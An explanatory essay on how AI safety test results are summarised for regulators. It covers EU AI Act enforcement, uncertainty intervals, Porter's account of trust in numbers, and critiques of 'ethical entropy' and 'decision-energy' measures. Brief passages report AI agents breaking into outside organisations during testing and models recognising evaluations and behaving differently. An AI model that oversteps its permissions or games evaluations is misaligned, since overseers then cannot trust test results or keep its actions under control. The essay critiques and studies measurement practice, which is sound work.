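# Pseudo-physical units, single risk scores and regulators' trust in AI safety claims

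## How a safety number reaches a regulator, and what it can mean

AI companies, and the outside organisations that test their systems, make public safety claims. A safety claim is a statement that an AI system's risk is below some level, or under control, made to someone who must decide whether to accept it. It is usually based on tests in which people or programs send a model hundreds or thousands of prompts and score the answers. Regulators, auditors, legislators and journalists see a summary of the results, such as a percentage, a probability, a letter grade or a coloured light, and rarely see the answers themselves. Some summaries use quantities named after energy or entropy. Such a quantity is a pseudo-physical unit if it lacks the definition, dimensions or reference standard that make a physical unit work. Other summaries combine many different results about a system or a company into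 a single risk score.

The format of a safety claim is separate from the evidence behind it. The same test result can be reported as a percentage or a grade, and both careful and careless tests can produce a green rating. If the format alone changes how much readers trust a claim, they may approve a system that deserved further review or delay one that didn't.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how journalists, policy analysts and members of the public find test results in developers' own reports, academic papers and public leaderboards. Developers usually choose the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for their own reports and decide how to combine them. Academic papers are hard for outsiders to read. Most leaderboards show a final score without the material a reader would need to check it.

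### Safety evidence under the EU AI Act

The European Union has a legal channel for such summaries. Article 55 of the EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely enough to damage public health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must evaluate each model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The article does not list specific tests or set a unit or passing score. Until a European harmonised standard is published, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

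*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplied much of the missing detail in its chapter on safety and security. Providers who follow it estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. Under Measure 3.4, the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and providers may express it as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in any other adequate format. The examples run from the word "moderate" to a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. Two companies with much the same evidence could therefore both follow the Code even if one sent the AI Office a word and the other sent a probability distribution.

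*Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* argues that if providers quantify their own risk, they could engage in "risk hacking" and end up in too light a risk class. The paper concerns a different part of the Act, the sorting of AI systems into risk classes, but the same incentive plausibly applies to a provider choosing how to express the risk of a general-purpose model.

The AI Office receives more than a headline figure. The Code requires providers to submit a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explains how the tests were run and scored, and provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more samples. It normally receives the report by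 the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If publication is necessary, the provider publishes only a summary, with "high-level descriptions" of the results and without anything commercially sensitive or useful to an attacker.

The Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office reviews the text at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so it may change.

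The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Commission's AI Office therefore has the legal power to repeat a developer's tests, which journalists and legislators generally lack, but it may not have enough staff to do so often. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36, while McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported 38 additional staff. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually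 Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked for documents. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, with additional Article 55 questions for providers of systemic-risk models. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, and that it then sent formal requests. Lawyers dispute how far the Act applies to such testing, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used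 for research or development before they go on the market. In November, civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify evaluation results, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### One result in six formats

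Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 test prompts and the model gives a harmful answer to 3 of them. Suppose also that an index maker gives an A and a green light to any rate of harmful answers under 0.5%. A reader can then see the same result in at least six forms.

| Format | What the reader sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage harmful | 0.3% | The number of prompts and the margin of error |
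| Percentage safe | 99.7% safe | The same, and any mention of harmful answers |
| Frequency | 3 in 1,000 | The margin of error, though a reader can work it out if 1,000 is the real number of prompts |
| Letter grade | A | The rate, the number of prompts, the margin of error and the cut-off |
| Coloured light | Green | The same as for the grade |
| Entropy | 0.02 nats | The number of prompts, the margin of error and whether harmful answers were rare or common |

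The last entry measures how unpredictable the answers are, so a model that gave 997 harmful answers in 1,000 would also score 0.02 nats.

The margin of error is large. With 3 harmful answers in 1,000, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%. If the true rate were 0.06%, a test of this size would find three or more harmful answers only about one time in forty, and if it were 0.87%, the test would find three or fewer about as rarely. Rates in between are compatible with the developer's result. For a service that answers a million similar prompts a day, the interval corresponds to roughly 600 to 8,700 harmful answers daily.

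None of the six formats shows this range unless someone adds it. The omission matters most near a cut-off. Under the index maker's rule, a model with a true rate of exactly 0.5% should get neither the A nor the green light, but it would give three or fewer harmful answers in about a quarter of such tests. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for weaknesses such as tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, but it lets the provider decide the size of the margin. A provider that compared a test result of 0.3% with the cut-off would pass this model, while one that compared the upper end of the interval would fail it.

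The raw samples in the Model Report might not help. If five of these 1,000 answers were drawn at random, there is a 98.5% chance that none would be harmful. The Code partly covers this gap by also requiring any individual record that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

### What the number measures, and on what scale

Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, call the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine the measurand. The figure of 0.3% could refer to several measurands. It could be the share of these 1,000 prompts that drew a harmful answer, which is a count with no sampling error. It could be an estimate of the rate for all the prompts the developer might have drawn in the same way, in which case the interval above applies if the draw was random. It could also be an estimate of the rate among real users, which depends as well on whether they write prompts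 like the ones in the test. The law concerns the probability and severity of actual harm, which also depend on what people do with the answers. Each step from the count to actual harm needs its own evidence, and the interval covers only the sampling error. The phrase "99.7% safe" presents the count as a measure of safety without evidence for any of these steps.

Samwald and colleagues address part of this under validity. They define internal validity as the accuracy of results within the test setting, and suggest demonstrating it with large enough samples and reported statistical power. External validity means that results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Both are standards for running evaluations, and Measure 3.4 does not require an interval beside the final estimate.

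Scoring adds another source of error, because a person or program has to decide which answers count as harmful. If a grader wrongly marked one harmless answer in 200 as harmful, a model that gave no harmful answers would appear to give about five in 1,000, more than in the example. Emmerson and colleagues used two language models as graders for part of their tests and checked them against two human raters. The models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. This suggests that the grading was consistent, but it does not show that the error rate was low enough to measure a rate of 0.3% reliably.

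A unit is an agreed amount of a quantity, used to measure other amounts of the same kind, as the metre is for length. A proportion such as 0.3% is one count divided by another, so it has no unit in this sense, but it still supports a good deal of arithmetic. How much arithmetic a number supports depends on its type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual four types of scale in 1946.

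| Scale | What the values mean | Arithmetic that makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Different names for different things | Counting cases, finding the most common | Type of harm: cyber-attack, manipulation |
| Ordinal | An order, with gaps of unknown size | Ranking, finding the median | Grades, coloured lights, "moderate" and "critical" |
| Interval | Equal gaps, with an arbitrary zero | Adding and subtracting, averaging | Temperature in degrees Celsius |
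| Ratio | Equal gaps and a true zero | All of these, plus multiplying and dividing | Number or rate of harmful answers |

A harmful-answer rate is on a ratio scale, so 0.6% is twice 0.3%. Letter grades are on an ordinal scale, so an A is better than a B, but nobody can tell how much better without looking up the cut-offs. Averaging grades also assumes that the gaps between them are equal, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. Converting a rate to a grade therefore loses information that the reader cannot recover. Even on a ratio scale, the choice of quantity affects what stands out. A developer who halves the rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 0.15% could also report the change as a rise from "99.7% safe" to "99.85% safe", which looks like hardly any change.

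People may understand a safety score but not its limits. Emmerson and colleagues built a public dashboard of AI safety ratings and asked 21 users about it. Twenty said they understood what the displayed score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The study used a small convenience sample. It also relied on users' own judgment of their understanding, and an objective test could well give a lower figure.

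### Trust, trustworthiness and two tests for distortion

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, distinguish trust, which is a user's willingness to use a system's results in a decision, from trustworthiness, which concerns how the system functions for a given task. A user's trust should match the system's trustworthiness. Their model also rates how well testers know a system's performance on a four-level scale. A system that performs poorly can still be rated level 4 if testers have measured its performance thoroughly.

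A regulator usually has to decide whether to trust a claim about a system, whereas a user decides whether to trust the system itself. The regulator's trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with the quality of the evidence. A regulator can have good reason to trust a report that a model is dangerous, or to doubt a report that a model is safe, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

Distortion occurs when the format changes how much regulators trust a safety claim even though the evidence is the same, or when their trust doesn't change even though the evidence does. Each case suggests an experiment.

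One way to test whether the format of a safety claim affects trust is to change the format while holding the evidence fixed. A researcher tells one randomly chosen group that a model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of prompts, tells another that it was 99.7% safe, and asks both whether they would accept the developer's claim. If their answers differ, the wording caused the difference. The comparison is cleanest when both formats carry the same information, because someone who trusts a green light less than a full count with its uncertainty interval may be responding sensibly to being told less. A difference shows that at least one group has the wrong level of trust, but not which one.

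The other experiment keeps the format fixed and changes the evidence. Three harmful answers in 1,000 and thirty in 10,000 both give a rate of 0.3%, but the larger test narrows the confidence interval to about 0.20% to 0.43%. A researcher could also keep the count fixed and vary whether the prompts were chosen by the developer or by an independent evaluator trying to break the model. If trust doesn't change as the evidence gets better or worse, readers are responding to the format alone. Printing the details of the evidence would then solve the problem only if the format had left them out, not if readers already had them and overlooked them.

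Distortion can lower trust as well as raise it. A developer who publishes "0.3%, with a 95% interval of 0.06% to 0.87%" gives readers more information than a rival who publishes only 0.3%, but the wide range may make the more open company look less certain. If regulators react that way, developers learn to leave the interval out. A red light for a rate just over the cut-off can likewise hide a sound test and a small problem, because a disaster would get the same colour. An official who has seen too many meaningless units may start to discount every number a company sends, including the good ones. Too little trust can delay a system that is safe enough, and it can lead a supervisory unit of a few dozen people to recheck solid evidence while weaker evidence elsewhere goes unread.

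## Why institutions that are not trusted turn to numbers

An official in Brussels who reads that a model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of prompts has probably never met the people who ran the test. The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued in 2020), traces much of the modern reliance on numbers to this kind of distance. The book is about accountants, engineers and civil servants in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, not AI. Porter thinks they took up calculation mostly to defend their decisions to people who distrusted them, rather than to imitate the natural sciences, which is a common explanation.

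### Rules in place of judgement

Porter argues that members of a close group can rely on skill, unwritten know-how and reputation, while strangers need something more explicit. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), an essay restating his thesis, calls quantification a "technology of distance". A number can pass between people who have never met, provided they agree on how to produce it. Reaching that agreement may take political force. Livingstone recounts in *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* that regions of eighteenth-century Europe measured grain by their own bushels and regarded the local bushel as a symbol of liberty. Trade over longer distances needed a common measure, and only the state had the power to impose one.

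A common measure is not enough if the person using it has a stake in the answer. Porter illustrates this with income tax. If the authorities asked people to pay a fair share, many would plead hardship or point to other good they had done. So the authorities write detailed rules, accountants look for loopholes, and the authorities write more rules. Experts who decided each person's bill individually might do better, but taxpayers would soon suspect them of favouritism.

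Officials tend to bind themselves to rules when others attack their judgement. *The Challenge of Quantification* (Di Fiore, Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues, 2022) quotes Porter's remark that objectivity "lends authority to officials who have very little of their own". Porter's account differs from the familiar picture of technocrats who use numbers to seize power. He argues that economists gain influence over public spending because people assume that the rules dictate their results, so critics can damage them badly by showing that they made a creative choice.

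Porter calls this ideal mechanical objectivity, meaning that people follow fixed rules that leave as little as possible to their own judgment. In an interview, Florin and Porter's *The Greatest Number*, he describes the hope behind it as a measurement on which any two experts would agree, although agreement does not guarantee that the measurement is correct.

Experts whose standing is secure can rely more on personal trust. In his review *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), Jerome Ravetz points to the book's last chapter, on high-energy physicists. Their work is full of measurement, but they rely heavily on what they know of each other as researchers when deciding which results to believe, and few outsiders are in a position to demand more.

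Weaker fields were trusted less. According to Porter, formal statistical tests entered psychology largely through educational testing and through parapsychology, whose claims were so suspect that its researchers needed any sign of objectivity they could find. While statisticians were still arguing over the right methods, psychologists, sociologists and economists wrote textbooks that blended the rival schools and taught the result as the one correct procedure. AI evaluation is also a young field with many outside critics, so Porter's account would lead us to expect its practitioners to adopt standard protocols and scores before they agree on what those should be.

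### Engineers, accountants and actuaries

The main American example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built flood defences and waterways. Members of the congressional committees that oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, so they rarely checked its calculations closely. A 1936 flood control act then required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. A project with $12 million in benefits and $10 million in costs would pass with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2.

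Opponents learned to dispute the ratio. Electricity companies, which disliked public dams, argued that the Corps had exaggerated the value of the dams' power by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railway companies questioned the Corps' forecasts of freight on new waterways. The opponents won few of these disputes, but they forced the Corps to explain its sampling, its interest rates and its estimates of savings.

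The Corps' worst dispute was with another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them depended on the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits, but the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. It helped persuade officials that they needed uniform methods, which the government's budget office promoted. The agencies increasingly brought in academic economists to apply them. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, stresses that engineers practised this kind of analysis before economists did.

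In the Kings River case, both agencies reported benefits in dollars but calculated them by different methods. Two AI developers can likewise both report a percentage of harmful answers but use different prompts and definitions of harm. A reader who ranks one developer above the other is then comparing their methods as much as their models.

American accountants also lost much of their discretion. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that accounting was an art of interpretation and that figures alone could mislead investors. Regulators worried more that investors would lose confidence in accounts that lacked standard categories. The profession eventually created its own standards board to keep a government agency from dictating everything. Porter notes that legal accounts can still be thoroughly misleading, and that auditors generally do not print an opinion on whether the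 company is financially healthy.

British actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, had faced similar pressure in the nineteenth century and resisted it. After a series of scandals, Parliament wanted to know how the state could tell a sound insurer from a failing one. Experienced actuaries replied that this took judgement, and that a uniform rule could make every company wrong in the same way. That technical point was reasonable, and it applies equally to a benchmark that every AI developer uses. Less attractively, they also said, as Ravetz tells it, that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly, and they proposed to settle matters through private understandings.

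French state engineers, who planned public works, held out against pressure to turn their expert judgement into rules. Hagendijk, in a review essay on the book, reports Porter's explanation that they formed a professional elite that was firmly part of a centralised state. They still calculated a great deal, and argued among themselves about how to estimate road traffic, so heavy use of numbers is not in itself a sign of weakness. The American engineers and accountants were weaker because outsiders could make them follow a public rule and hold them to the result.

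By this standard, AI developers in Europe have kept much of the freedom the actuaries had. The EU's code of practice requires them to disclose far more than the actuaries wanted to, but it lets them choose the form of the risk estimate and the size of the safety margin.

### Common metrics and audits of procedure

To calculate a benefit-cost ratio, someone must first express flood protection, cheap freight and electricity in the same currency. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. They analyse it as a form of power and consider what is at stake when people call something incommensurable. Whoever sets the conversion rates decides how much of one thing makes up for the loss of another, but later readers of the ratio see only the result.

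Even the simple rate of 0.3% involves some commensuration. It counts an insult and a usable poison recipe as one harmful answer each. A tester could give the recipe more weight, but would have to choose how much more, because the prompts and answers do not determine it.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that political demands for accountability spread auditing from company finances to medicine, teaching, the environment and other fields. Auditors cannot repeat all the work of a hospital or university, so they increasingly examine its internal controls instead, such as its procedures and records, and the organisation learns to work in a form that auditors can check. Power concludes that efficiency and effectiveness are "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself" (quoted in Times Higher Education's review, *In checking, we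 trust*).

Similarly, an auditor of the 0.3% claim might confirm that the developer ran 1,000 prompts, kept the records and applied its published cut-off, without asking whether the prompts resemble what real users write. A reader who sees the word "audited" beside the figure may well assume that somebody checked the model's safety. Checking procedures can catch invented or missing data, but it supports a much narrower claim.

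### Who measures AI systems, and who chooses the cut-off

Under mechanical objectivity, a result should not depend on who is measuring. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), argue that AI oversight falls short of this because developers and evaluators both work among companies that want to outscore each other on public tests. They cite the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that people who know how they will be assessed start to work towards the measure rather than its purpose. The problem is much older than AI. Mennicken and Salais (2022), in *The New Politics of Numbers*, describe research on English hospitals that summed up the effect of government targets as "hitting the target and missing the point".

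An AI model may behave differently while it is being evaluated, a difficulty the Army engineers did not face when estimating the benefits of a dam. Gasser and colleagues point to evidence that advanced models can recognise evaluations, and they compare the danger with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. They add that a model may adapt to a test without any human telling it to. Their essay goes too far in describing models as learning from an evaluation while it is under way, because testers normally leave a model's parameters unchanged. Adaptation is more likely to happen between tests, when developers use earlier results to guide training or when test questions leak into the training data. OpenAI disclosed such a leak for several standard benchmarks in its technical report on GPT-4.

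They propose that several evaluators with different incentives test the same systems, and that benchmarks expire unless someone shows that they still measure what they are supposed to. They also say that a single score "invites overconfidence" by hiding trade-offs. This is plausible, but their essay includes no experiment on how readers respond to such scores.

Even a test run by a wholly independent body would not settle how much risk is acceptable. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski, a law professor, warns that risk regulation can present policy choices as technical ones, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the "science charade". In Kaminski's example from food safety, regulators needed to convert the results of animal studies of cancer-causing substances to humans. They chose a factor of one hundred largely by intuition, though it looked like a scientific constant.

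The 0.5% cut-off in the running example is similar. Statisticians can estimate whether a model's rate of harmful answers is below 0.5%, but whether 0.5% is low enough is a value judgement that depends on how bad the harms are, who suffers them and what the model is good for. A green light combines the two, and a reader who disagrees with the judgement may not notice that anyone made it.

Kaminski also worries that harms that are hard to count, such as damage to dignity or autonomy, can be overlooked, and that contested decisions can pass to private organisations. Her example of the second is the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, which left much of the technical substance to private standards bodies. The final Act still relies on harmonised standards for some of its detail, so the concern remains, though her analysis does not cover the later code of practice.

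### Whether the demand for numbers makes them misleading

Porter explains why people demand numbers, but this does not show that the numbers mislead anyone. American drug regulators wanted statistical tests partly because outsiders could not easily tell expert discretion from arbitrariness, yet a well-run trial can still show whether a drug works. Porter accepts that the reason for adopting a method is separate from the accuracy of its results, and says that modern methods of quantification are not "evil or false". Di Fiore and colleagues likewise direct their criticism at excessive use of them.

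It is hard to separate distrust from other causes in Porter's historical evidence, because he compares a handful of professions that differed in country, period and type of work. One obvious other cause is the enormous growth in spending on water projects in the 1930s, which attracted opponents but also gave officials a good reason to calculate more carefully. Porter considers that growth as important for economic calculation as the legal standard itself.

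The cases also don't establish that numbers win trust. They show that officials hoped numbers would persuade their critics, and on the Kings River the numbers failed to do so. People who distrust an institution may distrust its numbers too. Mennicken and Salais describe declining trust in official figures even as governments use more of them, and cite a US study in which 68% of Trump supporters distrusted federal economic data.

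Porter's account suggests that an official who expects criticism may prefer a percentage to an expert's opinion because it is easier to defend, even if the official doesn't find it more convincing. The format would then change the decision without changing what the official believes. Researchers who asked only whether officials accepted a claim would not learn whether they believed it or just found it easier to defend. Unlike historical cases, experiments on auditors and other professionals can test such reactions directly.

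Ravetz offers a counterexample to the idea that institutions must hide the weakness of their numbers. He writes that people in environmental risk assessment openly debate the figures, and that everyone knows values and assumptions affect them. The field flourishes anyway, and he thinks the admission strengthens it. He gives no data, and a field can flourish for other reasons, such as laws that require its services. But his claim is plausible, because a critic who uncovers a concealed weakness does more damage than one who repeats a weakness the assessors have already published. That would be a reason for an AI developer to publish the wide interval around its 0.3%.

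### Rules as protection for outsiders

The alternative to a flawed rule is often someone's discretion, which tends to favour people they know. In the interview with Florin, Porter warns against idealising a welfare system where a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. Even without ill will, they may respond to suffering close to them and overlook it elsewhere, and people who seem different are likely to do worst. He says that rule-bound rigour "enforces a kind of equality", though he would let professional judgement temper the rules.

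Informal regulation has also failed in practice. Ravetz partly blames the "mad cow" epidemic on the British style of regulation, which was closed and relied on private understandings. The government was complacent and did not even create a database of affected cattle and herds. An AI safety regime that relied on confidential conversations between developers and officials would have the same weakness. Small companies and the public could not tell whether a well-connected developer had been treated more leniently.

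A published rule gives outsiders something specific to challenge. The railway companies could attack the Corps's freight forecasts because the Corps had to produce them, and a civil society group can show that a company missed its own 0.5% cut-off far more easily than it can dispute the word "moderate". Mennicken and Salais point out that numbers can help people organise against those in power. But using numbers this way takes resources. The railways could afford to send representatives to congressional hearings, while Di Fiore and colleagues note that ordinary citizens lack the means to counter a number with one of their own. To challenge the 0.3% itself, a group would need access to the model, a few thousand prompts and people qualified to grade the answers.

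## Units and quantities borrowed from physics

Even a group that disputes a harmful-answer rate of 0.3% knows what the figure counts. Some researchers instead measure AI safety in quantities named after physical ones, such as entropy, energy and work, and one has proposed legal limits expressed in them. A physical unit such as the joule is defined in terms of other units, so two laboratories that burn identical samples of fuel should report the same energy. Giving a new quantity a name from physics does not give it such a definition.

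The borrowing takes four forms.

| What researchers borrow | Example | What is clear | What is missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical name with no defined unit | Decision-energy density | The formula | A scale for one of its terms |
| A real mathematical unit, applied to categories the researcher chose | Ethical entropy, in nats | The arithmetic | Evidence that the result tracks harm |
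| A real unit that stands in for risk | Training compute, in operations; task length, in hours | The quantity itself | How closely it follows risk |
| A probability named like a constant of nature | The Compton constant | Roughly what event it refers to | The assumptions behind any value |

Decision-energy density is a clear case of a pseudo-physical unit. Ethical entropy is a borderline case, because it is measured in nats, a legitimate unit of information, but its name suggests a physical law. Operations and hours are ordinary units, and people disagree only about what can be inferred from them.

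### How ethical entropy works

Entropy has two established meanings. In thermodynamics it has units of energy divided by temperature and, by the second law, never decreases in an isolated system. In information theory it measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and no such law applies.

*Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) uses the information-theory formula for entropy but borrows its framing from thermodynamics. It proposes a "Second Law of Intelligence", under which AI systems drift away from human goals unless developers keep applying "alignment work". The motive is reasonable, because a benchmark measures a model at one point in time and the model may get worse after release.

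To measure drift, Fadli sorts a model's answers into five categories: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, justified refusal, unjustified refusal, and off-topic. Three annotators labelled 1,500 answers by hand, and these served to train a small language model as a classifier. In the main experiment, each model answered 100 prompts 100 times each. Half of the prompts came from a test of common misconceptions and half from a set of harmful requests. The classifier sorted the answers, and the ethical entropy for each prompt followed from

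S = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in a category and the sum runs over all five. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

If all 100 answers fall into one category, S is zero. If 97 are helpful and aligned and 3 are helpful but misaligned, S is 0.97 × 0.030 + 0.03 × 3.51, or about 0.13 nats. Answers spread evenly over the five categories give the maximum, ln 5, or about 1.61 nats.

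The study compared less-aligned and more-aligned versions of the Llama, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini model families. Ethical entropy averaged 0.70 nats in the less-aligned versions and 0.12 in the more-aligned ones, which is 83% lower. An even split between two categories gives 0.69 nats and a split of 97.4% to 2.6% gives 0.12, so the more-aligned versions behaved far more consistently. Fadli suggests that regulators could cap ethical entropy at 0.2 nats, roughly a 95-to-5 split, and offers the measure as a way to show compliance with laws such as the EU AI Act.

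### A harmful model can score zero

The formula depends only on the sizes of the five shares, not on which category each belongs to. A model that gives a misaligned answer every time has a single share of 100%, so its ethical entropy is zero, which is the best possible score and falls below the proposed cap. For the same reason, the running example scores 0.02 nats with either 3 or 997 harmful answers.

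A model can also fail when all its responses are acceptable. Some prompts deserve either a careful answer or a polite refusal, and a model that gives each half the time has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

Entropy might still work as an internal alarm. If a developer already knows that nearly all of a model's answers are good, a rise in entropy means that other behaviour has become more common. But the developer knows this only from the five shares. The published algorithm returns the shares together with the entropy, so reporting them would take no extra work. A regulator would learn more from "97% helpful and aligned, 3% helpful but misaligned" than from 0.13 nats.

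Divergence comes from the same branch of mathematics as entropy, but it is a better tool because it requires researchers to state what safe behaviour looks like. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), a paper on safety in groups of AI agents, measures how far a system's behaviour diverges from a stated safety reference, and treats the system's internal entropy as a separate quantity. If the reference is a model that gives 3 harmful answers in 1,000, a model that behaves identically has a divergence of zero, and one that gives 997 has a divergence of about 5.8 nats.

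Fadli also reports a divergence of 0.42 nats between the more-aligned and less-aligned models. This compares one model with another rather than with a safety standard, so it shows that behaviour changed but not whether it improved.

### Small samples and a movable list of categories

The paper includes a monitoring system that takes 50 answers to each new prompt and calculates their entropy. If the result differs from the previous one by more than 0.001 nats, the system raises an alert and triggers retraining. Fifty answers are too few for such a fine threshold. The entropy is zero if all 50 fall in the main category, 0.098 nats if one falls outside it, and 0.168 if two do. The first stray answer therefore changes the entropy by 98 times the threshold, and the second by about 70 times.

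Such an alarm would go off most of the time. Suppose a model has a steady 2.6% chance of giving an answer outside its main category, which corresponds to the 0.12 nats of the more-aligned models. Two successive batches of 50 would contain different numbers of such answers about 73% of the time, and each difference would set off the alarm although the model had not changed. The alarm also goes off when entropy falls. The algorithm lists the 0.2-nat cap among its inputs but never compares anything with it.

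The list of categories matters as much as the sample. When Fadli reduced the five categories to three, the entropy estimates fell by 0.15 to 0.22 nats. That drop is larger than the average score of the more-aligned models and about the size of the proposed cap. Merging categories never raises entropy and usually lowers it, so a developer just over the cap could pass by adopting a coarser list.

The annotators disagreed more often when there were seven categories, which is a sensible reason to use only five. But a legal limit in nats would mean little unless the regulator also specified the categories, the prompts, the number of answers and the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are.

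### Alignment work in nats per step

Work in physics is a transfer of energy, measured in joules. "Effective alignment work" is the rate at which entropy rises in a less-aligned model minus the rate in its more-aligned counterpart. It was calculated from those two rates, without directly measuring training, correction or effort. The reported rates were about 0.013 nats per interaction for the less-aligned model and about zero for the more-aligned one, so the alignment work came to 0.012 or 0.013 nats per step.

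The entropy of a model that always gives misaligned answers never changes either. Under the formula, this model would get credit for the full 0.013 nats per step, and it would meet both of Fadli's proposed legal requirements, the 0.2-nat cap and the minimum of 0.01 nats of alignment work per step.

The reported drift rate is also impossible over the length of the experiment. At 0.013 nats per step, a thousand steps would add 13 nats, but entropy over five categories cannot exceed 1.61 nats. A model that started from zero would reach that maximum after about 124 steps. In the paper's case study of a chatbot, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions, or about 0.0007 per step, one-eighteenth of the reported rate. According to the methods section, Fadli assumed a constant rate of entropy production for the less-aligned models, so their steady drift cannot count as evidence for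 a law of drift.

### What the validation supports

The classifier reached 94.2% accuracy on validation data, and the annotators agreed well with one another. On 200 further answers, the entropy calculated from the classifier's labels correlated at 0.91 with the entropy calculated from human labels. This is good evidence that the classifier can label answers in place of the annotators.

This is not evidence that entropy measures safety. Both figures come from the same formula, so a set of uniformly misaligned answers would get a perfect score from both the humans and the classifier. A regulator would want to see ethical entropy compared with an independent measure of harm, but the study makes no such comparison.

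The 83% fall is also harder to interpret than it looks. Fadli had no access to versions of Claude and Gemini without alignment training and instead used older or less safety-focused releases, such as Gemini 1.0 Pro as the baseline for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Successive releases differ in many ways besides alignment. Fadli acknowledges this, and also that the five categories may not capture strategic deception.

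### Energy and entropy without a unit

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, discuss AI systems that make many consequential decisions quickly. They define the decision-energy density of a person, institution or AI system as the rate at which it makes decisions, multiplied by their average impact and by their reach, which is the number of places where the decisions take effect. Rate and reach can be counted, but impact has no unit.

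Suppose one system reschedules 1,000 hospital appointments an hour, and another makes two decisions an hour about an electricity grid, each carried out at ten substations. If moving an appointment has an impact of 1, the hospital system scores 1,000, and the grid system scores 20 times the impact of a grid decision. The hospital system has more decision-energy if that impact is 10, but the grid system has more if it is 100. This is another case of commensuration, with no specified conversion rate between the two kinds of impact.

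The physical vocabulary adds little. A density is normally a quantity divided by a volume or area, but the formula divides by neither, and a quantity per hour is closer to power than to energy. Shu and Wei accept that decision-energy is not "a conserved physical magnitude" and compare it with market power, an economic concept that needs no physical basis. The comparison gives them only limited support, because economists can estimate market power, for example from the gap between a firm's price and its costs.

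Their proposed limits on AI authority do not need the concept. AI systems would have no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, and no direct control of critical resources such as weapons, computing clusters or privileged credentials. They also could not expand their own permissions faster than a fixed rate without outside approval. An auditor could check much of this against a list of what a system is allowed to do.

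Shu and Wei also present a theorem that these limits keep the largest amount of control with humans. They argue that the limits cap an AI system's total, but they never derive that the cap is below the human total, which would require the missing scale for impact. Growth at a slow permitted rate also has no upper limit over time.

The same paper contains a more useful calculation, which uses ordinary probability and which readers can check without any notion of energy. If each of N independent actions has a chance p of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A one-in-100,000 risk per action becomes a 63% risk over 100,000 actions.

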